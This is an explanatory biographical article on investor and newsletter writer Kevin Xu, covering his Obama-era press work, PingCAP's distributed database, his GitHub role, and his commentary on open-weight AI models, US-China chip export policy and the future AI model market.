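# Kevin Xu: from the Obama administration and GitHub to Interconnected Capital

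## Who is Kevin Xu, and what did he do in the Obama administration?

Kevin S. Xu is an investor who writes about the business and politics of technology, especially artificial intelligence and the rivalry between the United States and China. He writes a newsletter called *Interconnected* and runs an investment fund, Interconnected Capital. Earlier he held a senior job at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, worked for a database start-up called PingCAP, and did press work in Barack Obama's administration. He came to North America from China as a child and now lives in Nashville.

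In Interconnected Capital's *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026), a letter he signed on July 22, 2026, Xu describes the fund as long-only, meaning that it buys shares it expects to rise and does not bet on falls as a strategy. It invests in the "picks and shovels" of AI, which are companies that sell what the AI industry needs to build, such as chips, networks, data centers and software. The phrase goes back to the gold rushes, when merchants could make money selling tools whether or not the miners struck gold.

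Xu's work is hard to follow without knowing two terms. Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change under a public license. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds) anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers can use it only through the owner's service. The developer of an open-weight model may still withhold the training data and code, so open-weight does not mean fully open source. People who download the model can run and adjust it but usually can't rebuild it from scratch. Xu, like much of the industry, often writes "open source AI" when he means open-weight models.

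Most of the record of Xu's life is his own account. He gave the fullest version in a 2023 self-introduction for readers of Interconnected, and a shorter one there at the end of 2024. Few details come from other sources. The best of these is an official staff list that includes his name, republished by the Los Angeles Times in *White House salaries, 2012*. The summary of a 2019 podcast, The New Stack's *How PingCAP’s TikV Is Set to Process Transactions from China's 800 Million*, gives the years of his law studies, presumably as he gave them to the interviewer. His profile on the start-up jobs site Wellfound gives his year at Brown, and ChinaFile (2024), an online magazine about China, listed him as a fund founder by September 2024.

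| Date | What he did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Finished at Brown University and joined Obama's first presidential campaign | Wellfound; Interconnected |
| After the 2008 campaign | Press and communications work at the Commerce Department (exact dates unknown) | Interconnected |
| 2012 | Press assistant at the White House | Los Angeles Times |
| 2014 to 2017 | Stanford Law School | The New Stack |
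| 2019 | General manager of global strategy and operations at PingCAP | The New Stack |
| February 2020 | Started the newsletter | Interconnected |
| 2021 | Joined GitHub | Interconnected Capital |
| By September 2024 | Founded Interconnected Capital | ChinaFile |

### From China to the 2008 campaign

After moving from China to Canada, Xu went to high school in California and then studied international relations at Brown University. He wanted to become a diplomat but would instead, in his words, "stumble" into the Obama campaign after graduation. In 2023, he still thought it was probably the best job he had ever had.

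Xu told the podcast directory Listen Notes, in an interview around the end of 2019, that the job was in political organizing. In an American campaign, that usually means recruiting volunteers to knock on doors and call voters. He names North Carolina and New Hampshire among the states he worked in. Both were closely fought in 2008, but he does not say when he worked in either or for how long. He also writes of "presidential campaigns" in the plural, but describes only Obama's first.

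Tony Nagatani, who now works in Hollywood, met Xu when both were on Obama's campaign staff in 2008, and the two later started a podcast about Asian American politics. They also appeared together on another show, Asian America (2019), to talk about working for the campaign. Nagatani's account lends some support to Xu's, though it is not strictly independent because he is Xu's friend and collaborator.

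### Press work at Commerce and the White House

Xu says he then spent "a few years" in Washington, working on press and communications at the Commerce Department and the White House. He describes himself as a former political appointee. Unlike most federal employees, who are civil servants and keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands, political appointees are chosen by the administration in power, can be dismissed at any time, and normally leave when the president does. They include cabinet secretaries, but also many junior aides in their twenties. Administrations have long recruited appointees from among former campaign workers.

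Communications appointees put the administration's case to the public, mostly through reporters. Junior appointees draft press releases, track coverage, take reporters' questions and find officials who can answer them, and arrange interviews and events. Another Obama appointee, in an account on the U.S. Department of Commerce website, describes starting as a White House media intern working 60-hour weeks, then joining Commerce as a press assistant and being promoted twice in the next two and a half years.

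Xu seems to have worked at Commerce first and then at the White House. His English self-introduction names both employers without giving an order, but in the Chinese version of the same post he writes that he served at Commerce and then at the White House. The White House staff lists fit that order. The White House's *2013 Annual Report to Congress on White House Staff* (2013) explains that since 1995 the White House has had to send Congress a yearly report with the title and salary of every White House Office employee. Xu is not in the Los Angeles Times' *White House salaries, 2011*, but the 2012 list includes "Xu, Kevin S.", a press assistant with a salary of $42,000 a year.

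This is almost certainly the same man. He signs his investment letters "Kevin S. Xu", his Twitter handle was @kevinsxu, and the job is the kind he describes. He therefore joined the White House staff between the 2011 and 2012 reports. His departure date is less clear. He started at Stanford in 2014, so he spent at most about three years at the White House, and the staff lists for 2013 and 2014 would narrow that further. A search for his title and dates at Commerce found nothing, so the only evidence for that job is his own account and the biographies that repeat it.

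The entry also shows that he was a junior employee. His salary of $42,000 was near the bottom of the White House pay scale in 2011, when the median was $69,115 and the lowest, excluding a few unpaid staff, was $41,000. The five press assistants that year each earned $42,000 or $45,000. In 2012 an assistant press secretary, a step or more above him, earned $84,250, and the director of communications earned $172,200.

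Xu's daily duties are less clear. The White House Transition Project's *Press Secretary* (2024), a guide for incoming administrations, divides the Obama press operation into an "upper" press office, a "lower" press office and a media affairs section. Broadly, the press secretary works from the upper office, while the lower office, close to the briefing room, handles reporters' daily questions. Media affairs handles outlets beyond the regular White House press corps; its 2011 staff included directors for African American, Hispanic and "specialty" media. Xu's title would fit any of these. Stanford Law School's *Kevin Xu*, a speaker's biography from his student days, calls his work in both jobs "policy communications", which suggests that he explained policy to the press and gives no sign that he helped make it.

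Later biographies leave out his rank. The Wire China's columnist page, *Kevin Xu*, says he "served in the White House and Department of Commerce", and ChinaFile's wording is nearly the same. The magazine Noema calls him a "former Obama White House staffer". These descriptions are accurate, but they are so close to Xu's own wording that the outlets probably printed what he sent them, as outlets usually do with contributors. They should not count as separate confirmation. A reader who sees only the short version could easily assume that Xu was a policy adviser on trade or technology, which nothing in the record supports.

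In his July 2026 letter, Xu predicted that every candidate in that autumn's midterm elections would need a view on AI data centers. He said influential strategists were pressing candidates to talk about the topic, including "an old boss of mine from the White House", whom he did not name in the text. The 2012 list has Howard Pfeiffer, better known as Dan, as director of communications and Jennifer Palmieri as his deputy. As a press assistant, Xu might reasonably have called either of them a boss, but the description could also fit several other people.

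### What he says Washington gave him

Xu believes these years made him more alert than most people who write about technology or investing to how Washington works and to the mood of the country. He also says his writing can sound "pointed and aggressive" because campaigns and press offices are "ultra-competitive and oftentimes combative". He attributes some of this sharpness to his later start-up years, which left him impatient with commentators who have never run anything.

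As examples of the first claim, he cites posts that treat technology companies as political actors. One is about Meta, Facebook's owner, hiring a consulting firm experienced in campaign tactics to damage TikTok. Another covers the maneuvering among Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle over JEDI, a very large cloud computing contract at the Defense Department. A press assistant would be well placed to learn how such campaigns work, how people plant a story and what a politician needs from it, but would see much less of how officials settle on an export rule or award a contract. His claim to a feel for Washington is therefore most believable on messaging and public mood.

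He also came away with contacts. He and Nagatani released the first episode of the *Model Majority Podcast* on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They started it as a side project because, he says, they were "so distraught" at the election result. They drew their early guests from their own network of Asian Americans in politics, including members of Congress and cabinet-level officials. They released episodes nearly every week for about three years, at first with their own money and later with listeners' donations, which also paid for reporting trips to Democratic primary debates in Detroit and Ohio.

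The podcast is good evidence that Xu stayed interested in politics after leaving government, and it makes his political sympathies clear. He calls himself a "political junkie" and says he still has a strong sense of public duty, "however naive that may sound". According to his late-2024 post, he has traveled to Washington at his own expense for closed-door sessions on national competitiveness, and overseas for what he calls people-to-people dialogues. He does not say who held them.

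### Stanford

Xu entered Stanford Law School in 2014 and soon decided that working at a law firm would not suit him. His Wellfound profile does list Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, a Silicon Valley law firm, as a past employer, without dates. This was most likely a summer job, which is common for law students. He told The New Stack that he took advanced computer science classes because he found law school "boring".

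It is a little unclear how much computer science Xu studied. He writes that he took "all the graduate-level computer science courses" while at law school, and his biographies say that he "studied law and computer science", but none of them mentions a computer science degree. "All the graduate-level courses" is probably imprecise, since his favorite class, CS107, is part of Stanford's undergraduate core. It teaches how programs work close to the machine, including how a computer stores data in memory. That interest fits his later career, as he worked with low-level systems at PingCAP and then looked for them as an investor.

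As a law student, Xu co-founded Hilbert Technologies, which according to his Stanford biography aimed to apply AI to health insurance and law so that consumers could save time and money on their care. Xu remembers it as a chatbot for health insurance that came "a few years too early". An older biography on AAJA Studio's website also credits him with founding an e-commerce company, which he doesn't mention in either of his self-introductions. The insurance venture failed, and he went to work for PingCAP.

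## What did he do at PingCAP, OSS Capital and GitHub?

Xu now plays down his first attempts at running a business. In his 2023 self-introduction on Interconnected, he writes that he was "toying with building" the health-insurance chatbot, while the older AAJA Studio biography calls him the founder of both that business and the e-commerce company. Hilbert Technologies had a name and a stated aim, so "toying" is probably too modest. But the name of the e-commerce company is unknown, and there is no sign that either business had customers, investors or a finished product, so "founder" may be literally true but make them sound more substantial than they were.

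### PingCAP's database

He next joined PingCAP, which makes database software. Three engineers founded it in China in April 2015, and its early users included Mobike, a Chinese bike-sharing company.

Software Engineering Daily's *TiDB* (2019), a podcast episode with Xu as the guest, explains that PingCAP's database, TiDB, does the work of both a transactional and an analytic database in one system. When someone orders a ride on a phone, the app writes the order to a transactional database, which has to read and change single records quickly and without errors. Questions about all the orders at once, such as how demand varies by city, normally go to a separate analytic database, and engineers have to keep copying data from one to the other.

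TiDB is also a distributed database, meaning that it spreads its data over many machines and can grow by adding more of them. In *Introducing TiDB and TiKV*, a set of slides for a San Francisco meetup, Xu (2018) explains that the storage layer, TiKV, turns each row of a table into a key and a value. For example, the first row of a table of users gets the key "user/1" and a value containing that person's name and email address. TiKV keeps the keys sorted, divides them into ranges that PingCAP calls regions, and stores copies of each region on several machines. Those machines follow a protocol called Raft, which accepts a change only once most of them have recorded it, so no data is lost if one machine fails.

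Some changes affect more than one region. A transfer between two bank accounts, for example, must change both balances or neither. TiKV handles these changes in two steps. The machines first confirm that they can all make the change, and only then make it. Another component, the placement driver, tracks which machine holds which region, evens out the load and issues the timestamps that order transactions.

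TiDB is also the name of the layer on top of TiKV. This layer takes requests in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and fetches the data they need from storage. Because it keeps no data, an online shop can add servers to it for a big sale and remove them afterwards without moving anything in storage. It also imitates MySQL, a popular older database, so programmers can often switch without rewriting their applications. In the slides, Xu acknowledged that some MySQL features were missing and advised users to break big changes into batches of 5,000 rows. Mobike, with 200 million users and about 30 terabytes of data a day, used TiDB to warn staff within minutes when its bikes were failing to lock or unlock.

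Anyone can download and run TiDB for free, so PingCAP has to sell something else. The founder of OSS Capital, the fund Xu later worked with, uses the term "commercial open source" for companies that could not exist without an open-source technology alongside them. Such a company can sell almost anything, he says in Flagsmith's *OSS Capital's Vision for Open Source*. In the late 1990s, these companies usually sold support and services on top of free software, as Red Hat and MySQL did, according to a16z's *Open Source*, a history from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A newer option is to charge customers for running the software for them. PingCAP was moving toward this model by the end of 2018, when it previewed a managed version, TiDB Cloud. The free version helps attract customers because engineers can test the database before their employers pay anyone to run or support it.

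### Taking PingCAP abroad

Xu's first title at PingCAP seems to have been general manager of US strategy and operations, which Wellfound lists. By October 2018 he was general manager of global strategy and operations. He finished at Stanford in 2017, so he joined between then and October 2018. He was still at the company in July 2019 and had probably left by February 2020, when he started his newsletter.

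His task was to build PingCAP's team outside China and take the company into new markets. In the Chinese version of his self-introduction, he writes that he was responsible for all the overseas teams. The company had opened an office in Redwood City, in Silicon Valley, where it planned to win American users, build a local community of developers and hire engineers and "evangelists", who promote a technology to other programmers. In September 2018 it raised $50 million, partly to pay for expansion abroad, according to a copy of the PingCAP blog. There is no record of how many people Xu hired or how much the overseas business sold. He later wrote that building teams had been "a drain" because he is an introvert.

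A good part of the job was explaining the product in public, which is similar to press work. He spoke at meetups and on podcasts, and he is the main person quoted in *PingCAP bets on cloud native for its TiDB database platform* (2018), a case study by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source cloud software. He says there that Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, had raised PingCAP's productivity by about 15%. The figure comes from the company, and the case study, which was meant to promote Kubernetes, doesn't explain how it was measured.

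He also brought campaign habits with him. In *Open Source Creator Series, Part 6*, a guide for people starting open-source projects, Xu (2020) recalls working as a field organizer for Obama, when he phoned supporters, put on events and typed every contact and no-show into a database. He was surprised that open-source projects measured so little of their own organizing. He advises them to count the volunteers who regularly host local meetups (campaigns call them neighborhood captains), the people who come back (super volunteers), and the share who come once or never turn up (the flake rate). He reasons that nobody wants to be the first to try a new technology, so it helps to see other people in the room using it. The advice is sensible, but he gives no figures from PingCAP or anywhere else to show that projects that follow it grow faster.

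The New Stack interviewed him in 2019 at an industry conference in Shanghai, where he talked mostly about scale. He said China had about 800 million internet users, roughly two and a half times the US population, most of them on phones. On big online shopping days, billions of dollars could pass through a system in 24 hours, and he was interested in what engineers had to invent to keep it running. He thought this demand led the Chinese economy to produce better technology.

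He had made the same case a few months earlier in Software Engineering Daily's *China Scale* (2019). Chinese internet companies adopt new technology early "out of necessity", he wrote, and whatever survives their traffic becomes stronger. His best example is the retailer JD.com, which adopted Kubernetes in early 2016, less than a year after Google released the code, and was soon running it on 20,000 machines. The argument was also convenient for PingCAP, whose best-known customers were Chinese. He doesn't address buyers with modest traffic, who may have little use for a database that can handle a Chinese shopping festival.

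### Early investments

After PingCAP, Xu began investing in young companies, both on his own and with OSS Capital. The fund started in late 2018 and backs only commercial open-source companies at a very early stage. His exact role there is unclear. Opensource.com lists him as an entrepreneur-in-residence, usually an experienced operator who advises a fund's companies or works on an idea of their own. The byline on an August 2020 article, as reproduced by the news site Slashdot, describes him as an "investor and advisor", while The Org, a directory of company staff, lists him as a "portfolio partner". None of these titles shows whether he helped decide where the fund invested.

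The Org also lists AppFlowy, SigNoz and Athens Research as companies he invested in. All three built open-source products, so he was investing in a field he already knew. The Org doesn't separate his own investments from those he made with the fund, or give amounts or results.

### GitHub

In May 2021 he joined GitHub as senior director for international expansion strategy. In his post announcing the move, he called it a chance "to practice what I've been preaching" (Xu, 2021). He was looking forward to working with Erica Brescia, the chief operating officer. She had joined in 2019, when the site had about 36 million users (*Hello, GitHub! I’m Erica Brescia*).

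Xu was thinking about GitHub's growth before he worked there. Interconnected's *Discussion Transcript Global Developer Growth* is a conversation about GitHub's 2020 report on its users, and grew out of a post in which he asked where the next 50 million developers would come from. Three months into the job, he gave a conference keynote on nearly the same subject, *How to support the next 50 million open source developers*. According to its summary, more and more of them will come from emerging markets, many of them in Asia and the Pacific (Xu, 2021).

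He left GitHub in late 2023, after "two-plus wonderful years", to start his fund. In his farewell post on Interconnected, he describes his work as "formulating and driving" its global expansion strategy, "among many other things". He mentions a team but gives no countries, targets or results.

GitHub had 73 million users in 2021 and, according to GitHub (2023), more than 100 million in April 2023. But the number of users had already doubled in the two years before he joined, and it reached 180 million after he left, according to *GitHub’s path to a billion developers* (Hiner). As a strategy director, he might have contributed a little to that growth, but nobody outside the company could tell.

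The programs GitHub announced in those years don't show what Xu did there either. In 2022 it started a $10 million fund for open-source start-ups with Microsoft's venture arm, and an accelerator that would pay 20 developers around the world $20,000 each. Naytri Sramek, another senior director of strategy, explained the fund's aims to The Edge Singapore. GitHub also adapted its launch in India to local needs instead of copying its global programs, and Karan MV, its director of international developer relations, later described that work in the talk *Scaling DevRel internationally* (MV, 2024). Xu may well have contributed to either effort, but the public record doesn't link him to any particular result.

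### "Global by nature"

*Global by Nature*, Xu's four-part series from late 2020, sets out most fully what he had been preaching. He argues that the first phase of globalization ran on trade and created both great wealth and the inequality behind the nationalism of recent years. He expects the next phase to run on technology, with developers as the people who matter most. He defines developers broadly, as anyone who uses digital technology to build things, and puts their number at about 40 million.

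Xu thinks developers are "global by nature", partly out of necessity. By some estimates, half of what an engineer knows goes out of date within two and a half to five years, so developers are always learning, and they use good tools from any country. A team analyzing live data might combine a Swedish database with a Russian one, link them with French software, monitor them with a German tool and draw the charts with a Chinese one. Developers also form communities. At the meetups Xu attended for PingCAP, people from many countries talked about programming languages in accented English and hardly mentioned national interests. He concedes that these communities can be toxic and are mostly male.

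Xu's business argument follows from this. Executives used to choose a company's software, but over the previous 20 years developers had gained much more say, because employers compete to hire them and good developers like to pick their own tools. A software company that wins over developers therefore has a worldwide market from the first day, whereas Facebook had to grow country by country. Xu admits that it is hard to build a lasting business this way.

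Xu's description of how developers work is convincing, and he had seen it at first hand. He is less convincing when he concludes from it that the market is borderless, because even if a programmer in Shenzhen doesn't care where a database comes from, the Chinese and US governments might.

China is the obvious test for anyone planning GitHub's expansion. It had 7.5 million GitHub users in 2021, second only to the United States, according to Open Source For You's *How Censoring Open Source Coders In China Could Backfire*. Yet in 2020 China's industry ministry had picked a group around Gitee, a domestic rival, to build a national alternative. Xu wrote at the time, in Interconnected's *Can You Nationalize Open Source*, that if the ministry had simply wanted to support developers where they already worked, it would have chosen GitHub, which had more than 84,000 followers on the Chinese question-and-answer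 site Zhihu, compared with 243 for Gitee. So he knew, months before he wrote the series, that a government could ignore developers' preferences.

### Open source as American policy

In August 2020 Xu made a second case for open source, with more emphasis on the national interest, in *The Future of American Industry Depends on Open Source Tech*, a Wired article he wrote with Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. They complained that Washington was drawing up an industrial policy against China and leaving out open source. Open code develops faster, they argued, because programmers everywhere improve it, and it is safer because anyone can look for flaws. It also frees buyers from dependence on one supplier. Chip designers could use RISC-V, a free standard for the basic instructions a chip follows, instead of relying on Intel or Arm, and phone companies could build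 5G networks with OpenRAN instead of buying from Huawei, Nokia or Ericsson. Xu and Schneider thought supporting open source would do more good than giving Intel a few billion dollars more.

They raise the main objection themselves, which is that anyone, "friends or foes", can use open code. They reply that openness and collaboration suit America better than its rivals, so the contest is "America's to lose".

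America has since lost ground, at least in AI. a16z concludes that China now leads in open-source AI. It cites its own study with OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, which found that open Chinese models had as much as 30% of usage in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, and a16z, as an investor, has an interest in American policy. Still, China turned out to be much better at openness than Xu and Schneider expected in their article. They could fairly answer that Washington never took their advice.

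Some American politicians drew the opposite lesson and tried to keep open technology away from China. Zuhair reports in *US Lawmakers Reportedly Moving Towards Blocking RISC-V Access To China* that lawmakers looked for ways to limit Chinese access to RISC-V after Huawei released a surprisingly advanced phone chip in 2023.

### The RESTRICT Act

In 2023, while still at GitHub, Xu read all 55 pages of the RESTRICT Act for Interconnected's *RESTRICT China*. The Senate bill would have let the Commerce Department review and ban technology with ties to China and five other countries. Its list of priority technologies ranged from satellites to online shopping, and he was surprised that it included open-source software, since no company or country owns it. The government could review a product once it had sold a million units in the United States or had a million users there in a year. Xu wrote that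 the bill's passage was a question of "when, not if", and that it would be "game over" for Chinese technology companies in America.

The RESTRICT Act never became law. Xu had noted its sponsors in both parties and the White House's support. He also noted that the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it, but the only delay he foresaw was some haggling between the Senate and the House, which had a competing version. Critics on the right were already opposing the bill by late March, and The China Project's *The RESTRICT Act could unite TikTok, Tucker Carlson, and Shein* (2023) warned that it might struggle if more Americans came to see it as federal overreach. This was a bad miss for a former White House press assistant who considers himself well tuned to the mood of the country. By his own account, the bill let officials ban products but did not require them to, so "game over" also went too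 far.

He was closer to right about the general direction. In 2024 Congress passed a narrower law to force the sale of TikTok. By January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was warning that American restrictions on Chinese data and software could in principle reach goods as harmless as toasters, because so many devices now connect to the internet. Developers have still kept some of their ties. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, gave the opening keynote at a Beijing conference in 2025 (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source Without Borders*, 2025).

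In the RESTRICT post, Xu advised Chinese founders to forget about the United States and expand in Southeast Asia, Latin America or the Middle East. PingCAP seems to have shifted toward the United States instead. One version of the Kubernetes documentation lists it in Beijing and San Mateo, California, and a later one lists it only in Sunnyvale, California.

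## Why did he start the Interconnected newsletter, and what does it say about AI?

Xu published his first post on Interconnected in February 2020. At first he wrote twice a week, in both English and Chinese. Three months in, he wrote that distrust between Americans and Chinese was growing and already damaging technology and business. He wanted the newsletter to become a "communication bridge", though he admitted that this hope might look like "a fool's errand".

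He traced the problem to a lack of "information accountability". He argued that people who get similar information usually reach similar conclusions, but they also need to know who is responsible for it. Most information comes from faceless organizations such as media companies, think tanks and government agencies. Language adds to the distrust. When he wrote a defense of the video-call company Zoom, some English readers distrusted it just because he had also published it in Chinese, though some of them changed their minds after getting to know him. So he said "There's no one to blame but me" and would take personal responsibility for every word in both languages.

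Readers can hold a named author responsible, but a one-man newsletter usually has no editor to catch mistakes. Also, Americans and Chinese who agree on the facts may still want different things.

When he joined GitHub in May 2021, Xu cut back to one post a week. He started a paid edition at $100 a year in late 2023, after leaving the company. He wrote on Interconnected that by December 2024 he had more than 10,000 subscribers, including at least seven national governments. Only "hundreds" paid, so subscriptions probably brought in less than $100,000 a year.

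By then he had also stopped translating every post, after doing so for more than three years. His reasons were the workload, "probably some laziness" and the quality of AI translation. That last reason fits badly with his original one, because an author who leaves the translation to a machine no longer vouches for the words his Chinese readers see. His About page still calls the newsletter bilingual.

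### Operators and "armchair" experts

Xu tries to look at each event from the perspectives of builders (entrepreneurs and engineers), operators (managers who run companies), investors and regulators. In the Japanese part of his About page, he says he has seen the world from all four. He trusts operators most. In a May 2021 post, he contrasted their "lived experiences" with the "armchair expertise" of journalists and analysts, and promised guest posts by people working at start-ups.

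His example was Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, who had just announced that he would step down as chief executive. Experts quoted in some press reports said Beijing feared that popular technology founders might develop political ambitions. Xu thought this might be true of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, but not of Zhang, whom he saw as an introvert with little charisma. ByteDance had hired 40,000 people in 2020 alone, and Xu thought growth on that scale would wear down any manager, especially an introvert. He saw the resignation as the decision of a man who knew what he was good at.

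This is a useful corrective to reports that treated every Chinese founder as another Jack Ma. But Xu went much further, writing that the only opinion worth anything came from a chief executive of equal caliber. He quoted a tweet by Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. Collison praised ByteDance's growth but didn't explain why Zhang left. By Xu's standard, his own opinion wouldn't count either, since he had only built teams "a fraction of that size". And a Chinese founder under official pressure could hardly say so in his resignation letter, so a sympathetic reading of the letter can't settle why Zhang left. Xu mentions the "geopolitical quagmire" Zhang faced, and concedes that his account may be no better than the others.

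Operators also have products to sell and employers to please. Xu admitted his bias toward them, and while he was at GitHub his About page told readers where he worked and that his opinions were his own. This was a conflict of interest because he often wrote about the cloud business, where GitHub's owner, Microsoft, is one of the largest companies. Now that he is an investor, his interests have changed. In Interconnected's *While I Was Gone*, from September 2026, he presents Nebius, a cloud company, as a model for building data centers. The July letter discloses that his fund owned Nebius shares at the end of June, but the post does not mention it.

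### Who cites him

Editors and policy people find Xu useful, mostly on China and data centers. His About page links to seven items in the New York Times and six each in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal. The list covers outlets that have "cited or published" him, so it mixes his own articles with passing quotations. Jonathan Cheng, the Journal's China bureau chief, recommended Xu's article on the bidding for TikTok in September 2020 and quoted his point that running a fast-growing TikTok without downtime would be a valuable achievement for a cloud company. Xu has also discussed China's AI and American export controls on a Lawfare podcast. Xu says Ezra Klein's podcast and a New York Times op-ed by a union leader cited his data center dashboard in 2026.

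### Open models and DeepSeek

Xu's time at PingCAP and GitHub left him with a strong belief in open source, which he carried over to AI. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. The same day, Xu argued in Interconnected's *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss* that OpenAI would not have released it this way without DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open model R1 had caused a sensation that January.

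He pointed to several similarities. Both companies used permissive licenses, while Meta required a special license from any company with more than 700 million monthly users. Both models displayed their full "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI had earlier hidden it because competitors could train on it. Both companies also released some of their tools. He added that both published figures for the computing they used that were misleadingly low, because they counted only the final training run, not the work leading up to it.

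The timing supports him. Six months earlier, soon after R1 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company was on "the wrong side of history" on open source. The shared features are weaker evidence, since Alibaba was already using the same license as gpt-oss. Xu also calls gpt-oss "truly open source software", which is too generous for a model whose training data OpenAI did not release.

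Xu sees this as a rare case of "positive-sum" competition, in which a release in one country leads to a release in the other and developers everywhere benefit. He contrasts it with the fights over chips and rare earths, where each government tries to take something from the other, though he grants that some of the restrictions address real security concerns.

### Washington and chips

Less of his writing on policy is public. Only paying subscribers can read his "likes and dislikes" of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. His July 2025 post *H20 and the Broken Export Control Debate* (Xu, 2025) is also limited to paying subscribers.

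Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American export limits. The chip is best at inference, which means running a trained model. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, urged the government to block its sale to China because it was 20% faster at inference than the H100, a chip already banned from China. The Trump administration allowed the sales anyway, and Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* defended the idea of exporting inference capacity. Xu's subtitle was "Guess what, Chinese tech companies hate Huawei too!" Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, so he presumably thought Chinese companies would buy Huawei's chips only if they had to.

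He was more open-minded about the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025. In Interconnected's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, he welcomed its support for American open models at a time when the four best open models were all Chinese. He explained that university labs that might build such models can't get enough chips because data center companies usually want a three-year commitment from a rich customer before they build a large cluster. The plan proposed a market where buyers could get computing power immediately or in advance, like a commodity. Xu was intrigued but couldn't tell how it would work.

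The plan also proposed checking where chips are after export. Xu liked this because nobody could agree on how many were being smuggled into China. But he noticed that the plan did nothing about companies that legally install a large cluster in a country such as Malaysia and rent it to customers Washington objects to. He called a proposal to restrict the parts used to build chipmaking machines "quite an escalation". The post is brisk and informed, though he mostly says what he finds interesting and seldom what he would do.

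By June 2026 he was more critical. OpenAI now had to ask the government for an approved list of customers before releasing a new product, and he wrote on Interconnected that the American "crackdown" on technology was beginning to look like China's.

### Nine days in China's AI labs

From April 26 to May 4, 2026, Xu toured four Chinese cities with a group of American and British AI writers and researchers. In Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), he lists 11 labs he visited himself, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He found that "interns" do much of the labs' research. These interns are doctoral students in their mid-twenties who work full time for a year or two. Universities lack the chips to test the students' ideas, so professors are happy to send them to the labs.

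He reported that American export controls had made the labs' shortage of chips "irreparably worse", as he says he had predicted 18 months before. Some labs gave three-fifths of their chips to research and split the rest between pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which shapes how it behaves. It makes sense to test many ideas on a small scale first because a failed full-scale training run costs so much. One group's "jaws literally dropped" when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher.

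Xu also found the labs divided over open models. Some preferred to charge for access and saw no point in releasing a model with a trillion parameters or more, since hardly anyone could run it on their own machine. Others were almost religious about openness. One lab's leader said it kept his researchers honest, because outsiders could check whether a model was as good as they claimed. Yet the competitor that researchers feared most was ByteDance's lab, which keeps its models closed. These differences are good evidence against the idea that Beijing makes every lab release its models as part of a grand strategy.

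Because the conversations were private, Xu combined them and named no labs when reporting what he heard. That was probably the only way to get people to talk, but readers can't check much of his account, and Xu, who started out with "information accountability", might have said more about this limitation. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, warns that they met only a few people at each company, who may not have been typical. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after a conference that summer, gives some outside support on chips. It found that labs still wanted more advanced chips but had reorganized around the shortage, though engineers had to spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware.

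In June, Xu wrote about distillation, another way labs make up for what they lack, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to LawAI. In Interconnected's *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Xu pointed out that all three are independent companies, while labs inside Alibaba or ByteDance can use data from the rest of the business. China also has few firms that sell good training data. He therefore expected a crackdown on distillation to be a "temporary setback" for some labs and to matter little to the others.

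The explanation is plausible, though as he admits, the big companies may just not have been caught. He is wrong that a distilled model "can never be more capable" than its teacher, because developers can keep training it in other ways.

In October 2024 he titled a post for subscribers "The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026", a forecast that has not held up well. By autumn 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the company's own tests, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog.

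### A forecast for 2029

In his July 2026 letter, published on Interconnected (2026), Xu wrote that he expects the market for AI models to settle down by July 2029, much as the smartphone market did. He doesn't invest in companies that make models because he finds that part of the industry too confusing.

Anthropic and OpenAI would be like Apple and its iPhone system, iOS. They would make the most money, from devoted customers who are mostly locked in but don't much mind. Google and ByteDance might join them. Open models would be like Android, which many phone brands share. There would be a great many, serving particular companies, devices and trades. A good number would come from China, and others from the United States or countries that want their own AI. Each would earn less than Anthropic or OpenAI, but "all will do fine". He thinks that together they would do far more to spread AI than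 Android did to spread the mobile internet.

Prices already look a little like this. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), a million output tokens (word fragments) cost $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4. The delivery company DoorDash was using an older Kimi model for its simpler work.

The comparison is weaker on customer loyalty. People who leave the iPhone have to replace their apps and give up their blue message bubbles, but a company can often switch models by changing some code and testing the results. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes how Lindy, an AI assistant, dropped Claude Sonnet for an open DeepSeek model to save money. Many companies also use several models at once, while few people carry two phones. Xu cites OpenAI's plans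 for its own devices and an Anthropic advertising campaign during the World Cup as signs that customers will stay, but this is thin evidence.

Xu admits the analogy is imperfect, but the only flaw he names is that the AI market is bigger and has room for more winners. He says less about how an independent lab would pay for training without the advertising and app revenue that lets Google give Android away.

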